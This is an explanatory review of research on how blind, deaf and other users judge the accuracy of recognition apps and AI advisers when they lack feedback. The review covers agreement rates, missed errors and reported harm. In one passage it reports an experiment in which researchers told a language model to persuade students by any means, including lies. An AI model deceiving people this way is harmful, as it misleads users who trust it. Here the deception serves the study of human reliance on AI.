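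Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure for warning systems such as the smoke alarm app. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close together. It passed the 65% threshold when they counted all the times it correctly gave no warning, but failed when they left those cases out.

Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which users could see all the information available to the aid. Their estimate therefore has little bearing on a blind person using an app to read a label. If she would otherwise choose one of ten tins at random, an app that is right half the time would make her five times as likely to pick the one she wants.

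## Judging a system without learning the right answers

Without feedback, a user's main evidence about a system is how often it agrees with her. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments may have recognised a poor aid this way. The value of this evidence depends on how often the user herself is right.

### What agreement reveals

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as "same" or "different". The user and the system agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let a be the system's accuracy and h the user's. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in a × h of cases and both are wrong in (1 − a) × (1 − h), so:

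agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

A user who is right 90% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate system in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases, and with a 60% accurate system in 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%. If she is right only 60% of the time, she agrees with the first system in 58% of cases and with the second in 52%. If she can only guess, she agrees with every system half the time, so she can't learn how accurate a system is from how often she agrees with it.

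The table also gives roughly how many cases she would need to tell which of these two systems she had, with a 5% risk of being wrong. With feedback, she can compare every output with the correct answer, just as someone who is always right could.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate system | Agreement with a 90% accurate system | Cases needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
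| 100%, or feedback on every case | 60% | 90% | 20 |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 35 |
| 75% | 55% | 70% | 110 |
| 60% | 52% | 58% | 740 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

This helps explain the face-matching result. People who were right on 76% of pairs would agree with a 97.6% accurate aid on about 63 of 84 pairs and with a 54.8% accurate aid on about 44, a gap they could easily notice.

The table shows a 58% agreement rate both for a good user with a poor system and for a poor user with a good system. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time will therefore mistake a 90% accurate system for a 60% accurate one. She sees the disagreements correctly but attributes her own errors to the system.

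Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out a related mistake. A person who treats the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will underestimate any adviser who does better than chance, unless she is always right herself. For example, the user who is right 90% of the time would conclude that the 90% accurate system was right only 82% of the time. She could correct for this by rearranging the formula:

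a = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

But this requires her to know h, and people without feedback often don't know how accurate they are.

Recognition usually involves more than two possible answers, which makes agreement between user and system more informative because they seldom give the same wrong answer. Suppose a blind woman has ten different tins and can identify half of them correctly by weighing and shaking them. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine tins, she will agree with a 90% accurate app about 46% of the time and with a 60% accurate app about 32% of the time. If there were only two possible answers and she was right half the time, she would agree with either app 50% of the time and learn nothing about its accuracy. She would also learn nothing if she picked one of the ten tins at random, because she would agree with either app 10% of the time.

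### Shared errors

The formula fails if the user and the system tend to make the same errors. A woman with low vision may confuse two medicines because their boxes look alike, and an app may confuse them for the same reason. Suppose she identifies 80 of 100 boxes correctly. App A also identifies 80 correctly and makes the same 20 errors. App B identifies 90 correctly, and its ten errors are all on boxes that she gets right.

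| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes identified correctly (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| Boxes on which the app agrees with her | 100 | 70 |
| Her errors that the app could correct | 0 | 20 |

If she judges by agreement, she will prefer App A, which is less accurate and can never correct her.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) created a similar situation with the speed-dating task. They chose 20 cases on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. That answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. Three models were also each right in 14 cases, but one agreed with the majority in 8 cases, another in 14 and the third in all 20.

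The 301 participants each saw one of these models and got no feedback. They then worked on ten more cases, chosen because people had felt unsure about them, where all three models gave the same predictions. Participants who had seen the highest-agreement model switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the lowest-agreement model, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate and followed it more even when it was wrong.

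On the first 20 cases, the model that always agreed with the majority made the same six errors as most people. The model that agreed least was right in all six of those cases. People therefore relied least on the model that was best able to correct their errors.

In a second experiment, 466 people were shown the model's score on the first 20 cases, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect on their reliance. Among people who saw a score of 80%, those whose model had agreed with them more often relied on it slightly less, though this could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who have often disagreed with a model and then learn it was accurate may start to doubt their own ability.

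### Confident agreement

A user can learn more from how often she agrees with a system if she pays most attention to the cases where she is likely to be right. Suppose she is right 95% of the time when she feels sure and 55% of the time when she doesn't. When she feels sure, she will agree with a 90% accurate system 86% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 59% of the time. When she feels unsure, the figures are 54% and 51%, so agreement barely helps her tell the systems apart.

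Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. It works only if people are right more often when they feel sure. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, although the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong.

Lu and Yin's third experiment varied how confident people felt when they agreed and disagreed with a model. Confident disagreements reduced people's reliance on the model if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but made no detectable difference if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about. People who feel unsure of their own judgment may therefore ignore even the errors they are best able to notice.

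This last result is less certain than the others. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight of the first 12 cases. Excluding people based on their answers can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

### Experiments in which people learned without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn how accurate their advisers are. In each trial, participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. They stated their confidence, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, and could then change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

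Over 500 trials, people rated the accurate advisers as more competent and moved further towards their advice. Neither effect was detectably weaker without feedback, but each group had only 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. In the group without feedback, the difference in ratings was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the difference in influence was.

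The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time on their own. By the formula, participants should have agreed with an 80% accurate adviser about 62% of the time and with a 60% accurate one about 54% of the time. Participants met each adviser 100 times, but someone who only counted agreements would still have ranked an accurate adviser below an inaccurate one more than one time in ten, so telling them apart was feasible but not easy.

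In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser, for instance, was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisers followed agreement. Accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings, though it had a small effect on how much the advice influenced participants. With feedback, accuracy had a large effect on the ratings, but participants still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

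A third experiment compared advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in how much their agreement depended on participants' confidence. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to an adviser who tended to agree when they felt sure. With feedback, they gave that adviser the lowest ratings, perhaps because agreement is of little help when you already feel sure.

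The results without feedback only partly fit the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The heuristic predicts the lowest ratings for the adviser who tended to agree when participants felt unsure, but that adviser was not rated detectably lower than the favourite. The lowest ratings went to an adviser whose agreement was unrelated to participants' confidence. The evidence that people count agreements is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give more weight to agreements when they feel confident.

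Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose their adviser. Across nine experiments, they found evidence that people can recognise accurate advice without feedback, but also that people lean towards advisers who agree with them. When participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them, those who had feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely from person to person.

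People may learn how good an adviser is more easily when the answer is a number. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the years of historical events and gave them advice consisting of a year and a range. As Jones and colleagues explain, someone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed can tell that 1450 is a terrible estimate, and that a range from 1100 to 2020 comes from an adviser who doesn't know. An estimate of 1778 may jog their memory. A yes-or-no answer contains no such clues, because every wrong answer is equally far from the truth.

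### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues expected people to learn from clues like these in conversations with a language model, but found that they mostly did not. In their second experiment, 128 students discussed five questions with a model, as in the first experiment, but never saw the right answers. The table shows how often students in the two experiments adopted the model's answer to the fifth question, on which it always disagreed with them.

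| Model's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. They had also felt unsure about the fifth question. The third experiment, with 420 students, removed both problems by assigning feedback at random and ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students were on average 95% sure of this answer, and the model generated an argument that it was wrong.

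Only about half of these students had a conversation with the model. The others saw a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer and gave no reasons.

| | Record all right, with feedback | Record all wrong, with feedback | Record all right, no feedback | Record all wrong, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

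Students who received feedback relied much less on a model that had always been wrong, but without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. The difference between 38% and 48% was in the opposite direction to the one expected, but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

The hints are the closest match to a recognition app, which usually names an object without arguing for its answer. Students followed hints much less often than conversations, but this doesn't mean that a blind user would ignore a label. To follow a hint, students had to give up an answer they felt almost certain about, while a blind user may have no answer of her own. The more relevant finding is that the hints' track record mattered only when students had feedback. This finding is imprecise because each group had only 39 to 61 people, so a real difference of around 15 percentage points could have gone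 unnoticed among students without feedback.

Students were also willing to follow the model before it had any record, as were the American adults recruited online for the fourth experiment, where this was clearest. These adults took advice from either GPT-5 (an OpenAI model) or another participant, and everyone got feedback. When the model disagreed with people on the first question, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After it had been right four times in a row, they did so 90% of the time, which was not a detectable increase. After it had been right on only two of four questions, they did so 55% of the time.

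Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they learn about errors, which would explain why trust stays high without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger similarly conclude that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. But a good record may also add some trust. The starting acceptance rate looked high because the model had argued for the right answer more often on the first question than on the last. In a fairer comparison, acceptance rose from 74% to 90%.

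### Noticing errors without distrusting the model

The students who got no feedback were still somewhat sensitive to whether the model was right. On the first question of the second experiment, they adopted its answer 88% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. On the first question of the third experiment, the figures were 65% and 59%, too close to tell apart. But over the first four questions of that experiment, students in conversations without feedback adopted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones.

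Students who saw only hints showed no such sensitivity, adopting 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. Since the answers alone did not help students detect errors, those who saw the model's arguments seem to have done so by noticing weaknesses in the arguments. A recognition app gives a label without an argument, so its users cannot check for errors this way.

How much more often people adopted the model's right answers than its wrong ones also depended on how sure they were of their own answer. Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments and estimated that the difference was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% sure and about one point for people who were 50% sure.

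Resisting a model's wrong answers did not make students distrust its next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

Students' opinions of the model changed slightly more than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, when asked how often the model had been wrong, students gave a rating of 3.0 out of 7 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had been right half the time or never. They still followed all three models equally often on the last question. In the third experiment, even these ratings reflected the model's accuracy only when students had feedback.

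The experiments differ from everyday use of an app. The first three tested psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing for right answers and had only five short encounters with the model in a single session. The researchers told the model to persuade the students by any means, including lies. A recognition app may misread a label, but it is not designed to deceive, and its owner may use it for years.

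### Why the results conflict

The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had much less to learn from than those in Pescetelli and Yeung's. The first four questions always included two the student had answered correctly and two she had answered wrongly, so a model that was always right and a model that was always wrong each agreed with her on two. This is the bottom row of the agreement table, where the user is right half the time and can't use agreement to judge the model's accuracy.

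The students could not use their confidence to judge the advisers either, because the researchers had picked wrong answers that the students felt very sure about. They balanced the questions this way to rule out learning from agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, by contrast, were right 71% of the time, met each adviser 100 times instead of four, and could compare four advisers.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can use agreement to judge an adviser when they know something about the answers and have enough cases to learn from. When agreement is uninformative, they don't seem to find a good substitute, even in the adviser's arguments. Persuasive language may make this worse by making bad answers sound plausible.

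A person who cannot see a label or hear a sound may be able to check a device's answers for some things but not others. A deaf woman who feels the front door slam through the floor can notice whether her app reports it, but she has no similar way to tell whether it would report a tap left running in the next room. When a model had agreed with Lu and Yin's participants on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it more for cases they felt unsure about. If she does the same, she will trust the app about the tap because it was right about the door, even though a loud bang is probably much easier to recognise than running water.

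## How often blind users notice recognition errors

Blind people can tell many household objects apart by touch, weight or sound, so they sometimes notice when an app names one wrongly. Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how often this happens in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. Twelve people took part in their own homes. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind with some useful sight.

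Participants had 15 grocery products, including regular and diet cola, two flavours of the same sparkling water, and several brands of snack chips. They picked up a product, photographed it with a phone app, and heard a spoken label. Then they said whether the label was right and how sure they were. If the app's confidence was too low, it answered "Don't know" and they took another photo. They went through all 15 products twice, for a total of 30 trials.

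The researchers had trained the app on 225 photos of each product, all taken by other blind people, but it was right only 76% of the time. On average, participants noticed 49% of its errors. They noticed 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice cut their average decision time from 6.8 seconds to 4.2 but did not detectably help them notice errors.

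| | Average number per participant | Share about which participants felt certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 3.2 | 76% |
| Right labels rejected | 0.8 | 40% |

About four in five of the labels participants rejected were wrong, but so were about one in seven of the labels they accepted. Participants felt almost as sure of the wrong labels they accepted as of the correct ones. If a typical participant had rechecked only the accepted labels she felt unsure about, she would have rechecked about three and still missed roughly three of the four wrong labels she had accepted.

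Participants easily noticed when the app confused chicken broth with diced tomatoes, because broth sloshes, but regular and diet cola feel the same. One participant discovered an error only when the app identified both cans of sparkling water as the same flavour, because she knew she had one of each. At home, she might have two cans of one flavour, or a product she had forgotten buying. In that respect the experiment was easier than daily life, but it was harder in another way, because participants had to remember 15 products that someone else had chosen.

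The study had only 12 participants, and they differed a lot from one another, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A real change of 20 percentage points between the rounds could also have gone undetected. But Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier study with a similar result for speech recognition, in which people without visual cues overlooked more than half of the errors. Most of the 12 participants thought that errors were not difficult to find.

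### Perceived accuracy when errors go unnoticed

Suppose a user assumes that every output is right unless she notices that it is wrong. Let a be the system's actual accuracy and d the share of its errors that she notices. If she never doubts a right output, the only outputs that seem wrong to her are the errors she notices, so:

perceived accuracy = 1 − d × (1 − a)

A blind user's estimate of a system's accuracy depends on d, the fraction of its errors that she notices. Her estimate is correct if d is 1, but if d is 0, the system seems perfect to her however many errors it makes.

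In the experiment, participants judged 86% of labels to be correct, but only about 77% were. The formula gives 89%, which is slightly too high because participants also rejected a few correct labels. Participants would not necessarily have estimated the app's accuracy at 86%, since someone who knew she was missing errors would have guessed lower.

Some blind users seem to assume that an app is correct when they notice no errors. Hong and Kacorri also interviewed participants about the apps they already used, covering 20 pairs of a person and an app. In nine pairs, the person never verified the app's outputs, and in six, the person reported never encountering a recognition error. One participant said of Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and describing scenes, "I assume it's correct when it reads it to me". Another said she wouldn't know if the same app was wrong.

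The formula has an awkward consequence when a system improves. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Before an update | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Errors in 100 outputs | 20 | 10 |
| Share of errors noticed | 50% | 20% |
| Errors noticed | 10 | 2 |
| Errors unnoticed | 10 | 8 |
| Perceived accuracy | 90% | 98% |

The update halves the number of errors, but the remaining ones are more plausible, so the user notices a smaller share of them. The app seems to her to make only a fifth as many errors as before, though the number she doesn't notice has hardly changed.

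This could leave her worse off than before. Suppose an output is worth checking whenever it has less than a 95% chance of being right. Based on her estimates, she would check every output before the update and none after it. But the actual accuracy is 90%, so she should still check them all.

### Explaining away wrong captions

A user may explain away an output that seems strange instead of concluding that it is wrong. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), researchers watched six blind people go through 14 tweets whose pictures had computer-written captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants that this would sometimes happen, and the doubtful captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really confident".

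In one tweet, the politician Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking on stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the skateboarder might be an old man, which would fit the message. Another tweet was a question about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant wondered whether the tennis player was gay.

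The woman who imagined an old skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50% and always asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it. Despite this general scepticism, she admitted that she would probably have shared the Clinton tweet, believing it showed a skateboarder. But this is one person's guess about what she would have done with a tweet that researchers gave her.

Participants also expected errors to be small. One said he would understand if the tennis racquet in a caption turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball. Someone who expects only small errors has little reason to suspect that a caption is unrelated to the picture.

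MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more suspicious. In an online experiment, 100 visually impaired Twitter users heard ten tweets with captions. Half heard how likely the caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and half heard how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). In each half, some captions gave the odds in numbers and others in words, but this made no detectable difference. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each caption helped them understand the image.

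| | Chance of being right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that fitted the tweet | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Captions that did not fit the tweet | 3.8 | 3.4 |

All four captions that didn't fit their tweets were at least partly wrong, so the lower rating of 3.4 was an improvement. People also trusted these captions slightly less when the wording mentioned the chance of error, rating their trust at 1.8 instead of 2.0 on a three-point scale. The wording explained only about 3% of the variation in these trust ratings. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's four ratings as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

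MacLeod and colleagues welcome the higher rating for captions that fitted their tweets, but this is less clearly a good result because some of those captions were wrong. One described a bear swimming, below a tweet that asked for wildlife photos, when the picture showed two otters. Another described pasta with pesto as a plate of food with broccoli. Mentioning the chance of error seems to have made people pay more attention to whether a caption suited its tweet. That helps them reject captions that don't fit, such as the one about the skateboarder, but not wrong captions that do, such as the one about the bear.

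### Newer models and subtler errors

Those captions came from software from around 2016. Most apps for blind people have since replaced it with multimodal models, which process images and text together. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (2026) compares the two generations. The older models often described things that were not in the picture, such as a frisbee, while the multimodal models very rarely did. The researchers also hid parts of each image one at a time to see which ones the description depended on. Google's Gemini relied on parts similar to those people used, while one of the older models relied on different ones.

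Blind users therefore probably hear far fewer descriptions of people or objects that aren't there, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, the app's photo descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained hallucinations (made-up details), rising to 35% for questions about text or graphics. The errors included a wrong address, wrong cooking times, and a medicine dose of 100 mg confused with 200 mg.

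Participants nevertheless reported high trust and satisfaction. They would have had difficulty noticing errors that might have lowered their trust, because a bottle of tablets feels the same whether or not the app reads the dose correctly. The app used GPT-4o. Newer models may misread doses less often, but blind users would find those errors just as hard to notice.

Answers have also become longer. In *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people had 418 interactions with an image-describing app, and its responses were typically more than ten times as long as what they had typed or said. Suppose an answer contains 20 details, each with a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, a third of such answers contain at least one error. A user who checks two details at random will find both right 96% of the time, and may then believe the other 18.

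These studies make it plausible that the share of errors people notice has fallen as accuracy has risen. They don't show by how much, because they differ in their participants, tasks and models. The drop from 50% to 20% in the example above is therefore a guess.

### How blind users check an answer

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who used recognition apps daily or weekly. All but one were totally blind or had only light perception. They checked outputs in many ways, each of which catches some errors and misses others.

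Blind users can most easily notice errors by touch or hearing when the app confuses very different things. One participant could distinguish tins of beans, corn and tomatoes by shaking them. Another heard an app describe a package as "possibly ice pop", but knew from the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. A third could tell from the material that the app had mistaken a lavender shirt for a light blue one. Touch would not have revealed this error if both shirts had been made of the same cloth.

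Context lets blind users correct errors in recognized text without help when the misreading makes no sense. Users who hear that a web address ends in "dot corn" know that the app has misread "com", and someone who heard of a snack called "Heetos" assumed it was Cheetos. Context is less helpful when the app misreads a digit in a price or a dose, because the sentence still makes sense.

Some participants tried their apps on things they already knew. One photographed the shelves of a familiar bar, and the app listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Another asked an app to read the extension number of a work phone, then called it to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor instead. Calling the number was a quick and conclusive test, but few labels can be checked this way.

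Another common way to check a label is to repeat the photo. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of six people, one participant usually took three or four photos from different angles and believed a label that came up three times. This protects her against a blurred photo, but not against an error that the app makes every time.

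Suppose a blind user has 100 products. The app always misreads ten of them in the same way and reads the other 90 correctly in eight photos out of nine, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If she takes three photos of each product, about 63 products will get the right label all three times, and ten will get the same wrong label all three times. Checking that the labels match catches almost all of the random errors but none of the persistent ones, so about 14% of the products with three matching labels are still mislabeled.

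A second app could correct a persistent error if it doesn't make the same one. But if the two apps disagree, the user knows only that at least one is wrong. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed someone who had photographed a room with two apps. One app identified an object as a clock, the other identified the same object as a hat, and the user was unsure whether it was either.

A barcode is more useful, because looking up a code doesn't depend on what the package looks like. A participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues scanned the barcode first, then listened to the app's description to check that it matched. But blind users first have to find the barcode. A participant in the earlier interviews sometimes spent six minutes looking for one on products from a Mexican shop, and then the app didn't recognise the product.

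Sighted people can catch even the most plausible errors. Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues asked them for help when something important seemed wrong, and asked casual questions when somebody was nearby. One asked drivers on the way to university about the colour of a shirt. Another compared an app's readings with what a sighted partner saw and concluded that the app had trouble with colourful packaging. This was more useful than correcting a single label because it applied to a whole class of them.

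In Hong and Kacorri's interviews, however, people most often verified an output because they felt uncertain about it. Someone who checks only the outputs they doubt will never discover how often the others are wrong. If the participants in the experiment had asked a sighted person to check a random 20 of the labels they had accepted, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

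### Blaming the photograph

Users who notice an error may still not blame the app. Sakib and colleagues report that participants often blamed their own photographs. One described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out", because the app couldn't identify an object if the lighting or distance was wrong. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had the same doubts about their own photography.

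Blind users who blame themselves for recognition errors may well be right. Nine of Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants said that framing a picture was difficult. When the app answered "Don't know", they most often turned the product round, which makes sense if the camera was pointing at the back of the packet. Sakib and colleagues call self-blame a bias, but they did not examine the photographs, so they can't tell from their interviews how often the photographer was at fault.

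A blind user who correctly blames an error on her own blurred photo can still overestimate the app's accuracy. If she will keep taking blurred photos, her estimate should include the errors they cause. Suppose an app is right 80% of the time, and she notices half of its errors and blames half of those on herself. She will then attribute only five errors in every 100 results to the app, and it will seem 95% accurate.

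Blind users get some help when an app reports that a photo is bad. One user told Alharbi and colleagues that Be My AI, an app that describes images, sometimes mentioned that a picture was badly taken or that something was blocking the object. Without such a message, a user can't tell whether to take a better photo or stop using the app for that kind of object.

### Checking with some sight

People with low vision can sometimes compare an output with what they see. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that recognises objects such as kerbs, cars and poles and highlights them on a live camera picture. The participants used the app outdoors for about a week and rated its accuracy each day they used it.

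All 12 participants noticed errors by comparing the highlighting with their own view of the scene, and they could describe the errors in detail. The app mistook puddles for pavement, missed kerbs in shadow, and recognised traffic cones only when they were upright. Some participants saw it highlight a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. A blind person who only heard the word "pavement" would have had no warning of the error.

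Wu and colleagues did not count the errors that participants missed, so their study doesn't show whether participants noticed most errors. On test images, the software had failed to find 17% of cars and 79% of pedestrian crossings, yet every participant's typical accuracy rating was at least 3 out of 5. Those ratings may still be fair, because participants chose what to highlight, and the software may find an object in one frame of live video after missing it in the previous one.

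Seeing an error also didn't show people why it had happened. Two participants thought the app became more accurate when they selected fewer kinds of object, and another thought so after she changed the highlighting style. The study did not test these theories. Two others could find no pattern in the errors and came to trust the app less. For instance, it highlighted a drink bottle as a pole but ignored a nearby bench.

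The people best able to check an app may also be the ones who need it least. One man gave NavSight a typical rating of 5 for accuracy but only 2 for helpfulness, because it outlined obstacles after he had already seen them. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, found a similar problem in interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people. One participant caught an error in a measurement because they already knew the subject. People who use an app because they know nothing about what is in front of them can't catch errors this way.

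### Scepticism and stakes

Many blind users are wary of recognition apps. People interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues advised beginners to play with the apps, learn their weaknesses and not rely on them. The same researchers cite an earlier diary study in which blind people generally did not trust an app's scene descriptions and sometimes tested the app on images they already knew.

Users also check more carefully when an error would have worse consequences. One person told Sakib and colleagues that she would double-check a medicine, but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. The people Dey and colleagues interviewed accepted AI help with emails and presentations, but preferred a human for financial and medical information. This matches the rule for checking, and a user can do it without knowing exactly how accurate her app is.

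Some people also trust their own knowledge over an answer that contradicts it. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026), 14 blind and low-vision people explored a map with a finger on a trackpad while asking a voice assistant questions. Eight used the trackpad to check spoken answers. Five heard an answer that conflicted with what they had felt or remembered, and four of them kept their own view. One of those four was wrong, having misunderstood a correct direction.

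Catching an error did not necessarily reduce trust. One participant had been to a shop that the assistant claimed was online only. He compared the error to the occasional glitches of other map services and kept trusting the assistant. Three others trusted it because they had noticed no mistakes. In tests before the study, it had answered 83% of questions correctly.

Interviews are good evidence of which checks people know and why they use them, but poor evidence of how often people check. They can't show how many errors people miss, because people can't report errors they never noticed. The woman who trusted captions only 50% shows how much someone's general attitude can differ from her response to a particular output. The interview studies by Alharbi, Sakib and Dey also recruited mainly through the National Federation of the Blind, an American advocacy organisation, and chose people who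 already used these apps. People who had given up on the apps or never tried them might be even more sceptical.

Hong and Kacorri counted the errors that participants missed, but no wrong label in their experiment had serious consequences. If participants had been handling medicines, they might have noticed more errors because they would have had a reason to look for them, or fewer because many tablets and bottles feel alike.

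To check more carefully when the stakes are higher, users must also recognise the stakes in time, and Dey and colleagues point out that they can't always do this. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed someone who used an app to read paperwork from work. The page gave a deadline as "10/01", meaning January 10th, but the app read it as October 1st.

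## Perceived accuracy and harm among blind and deaf users

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how often recognition errors cause harm. Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, surveyed 1,735 American adults who used AI, 1,070 of whom had a disability. It asked how accurate they found AI image descriptions and captions, and whether either had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder.

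Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *The AI Quagmire*. The table uses a later analysis in *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) that left out people who turned out not to use the tools. The harm percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | Users | Called the output "mostly accurate" | Reported a harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image descriptions** | | | |
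| All disabled users | 458 | 59% | 75 (16%) |
| Blind or low vision | 290 | not given | 61 (21%) |
| Sighted, with other disabilities | 168 | not given | 14 (8%) |
| Nondisabled users | 164 | 52% | 15 (9%) |
| **Captions** | | | |
| All disabled users | 527 | 50% | 70 (13%) |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | not given | 13 (24%) |
| Hearing, with other disabilities | 473 | not given | 57 (12%) |
| Nondisabled users | 315 | 59% | 14 (4%) |

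### Image descriptions: higher ratings and more harm

Blind and low-vision users reported harm more than twice as often as sighted users. Yet disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, rated the descriptions slightly higher than nondisabled users did. The seven-point gap in ratings is weak evidence by itself, since a gap that large between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

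If blind users miss many errors, as they did in Hong and Kacorri's experiment, one would expect them to give higher accuracy ratings and experience more harm than sighted users. Suppose a sighted user and a blind user each get 100 wrong descriptions, and the sighted user spots 90 immediately while the blind user spots 50. If one in ten of the remaining errors causes trouble, the sighted user has trouble once and the blind user five times, even though the blind user noticed fewer errors.

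But blind users also use these tools far more often. In the survey, 51% used image descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Suppose that the rest of each group used them weekly or monthly, in roughly the proportions reported, and that every use carried the same small risk of harm. A risk high enough for 9% of sighted users to report harm would lead about 30% of blind users to report it, more than the 21% who did. Frequency of use could therefore explain the whole gap in reported harm, even if blind users noticed errors as well as anyone.

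The stakes probably differed too. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users more often rely on descriptions for financial or medical information. One participant used AI to read tax forms and would have made serious mistakes without a human check. Another asked about the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI told her to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Both users caught the error. Users who miss an error can report it in a survey only if its consequences reveal it later.

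The participants were also self-selected. Baguhn (2025) invited the audience to fill in the survey through a public link in *Expanding the Evidence Base*, the slides for a September 2025 conference talk. People with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer, and 72% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the percentages don't show how common harm is among all blind or deaf users. The individual accounts still show that harm happens and what form it takes.

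The ratings can't show whether people trusted the tools too much, because nobody measured the tools' actual accuracy. A user who rates an app 90% accurate may be correct, or the app may be wrong 40% of the time and she notices only a quarter of its errors. The survey answers are even vaguer, because "mostly accurate" may mean 70% to one person and 95% to another.

### Captions: whether deaf users see more of the errors

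Disabled users rated captions lower than nondisabled users did, by a margin that is harder to attribute to chance. Silverman and colleagues think the contrast with image descriptions suggests that disabled people notice caption errors more easily than description errors.

This is plausible for many caption errors. A deaf viewer may see that the words don't match the speaker's lips, or that a sentence makes no sense. Anyone who knows TikTok can mentally correct "tick tock" in a caption. Many people who are hard of hearing can also compare the captions with what they hear.

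However, noticing errors well can't by itself explain why a deaf person would rate captions lower than a hearing person does. Someone who hears the speech clearly and pays attention can check every word, so she should notice nearly all the errors. A deaf person who notices most of them would rate the same captions about the same or slightly higher. Something else must have lowered the ratings, such as greater dependence on the captions or worse captions.

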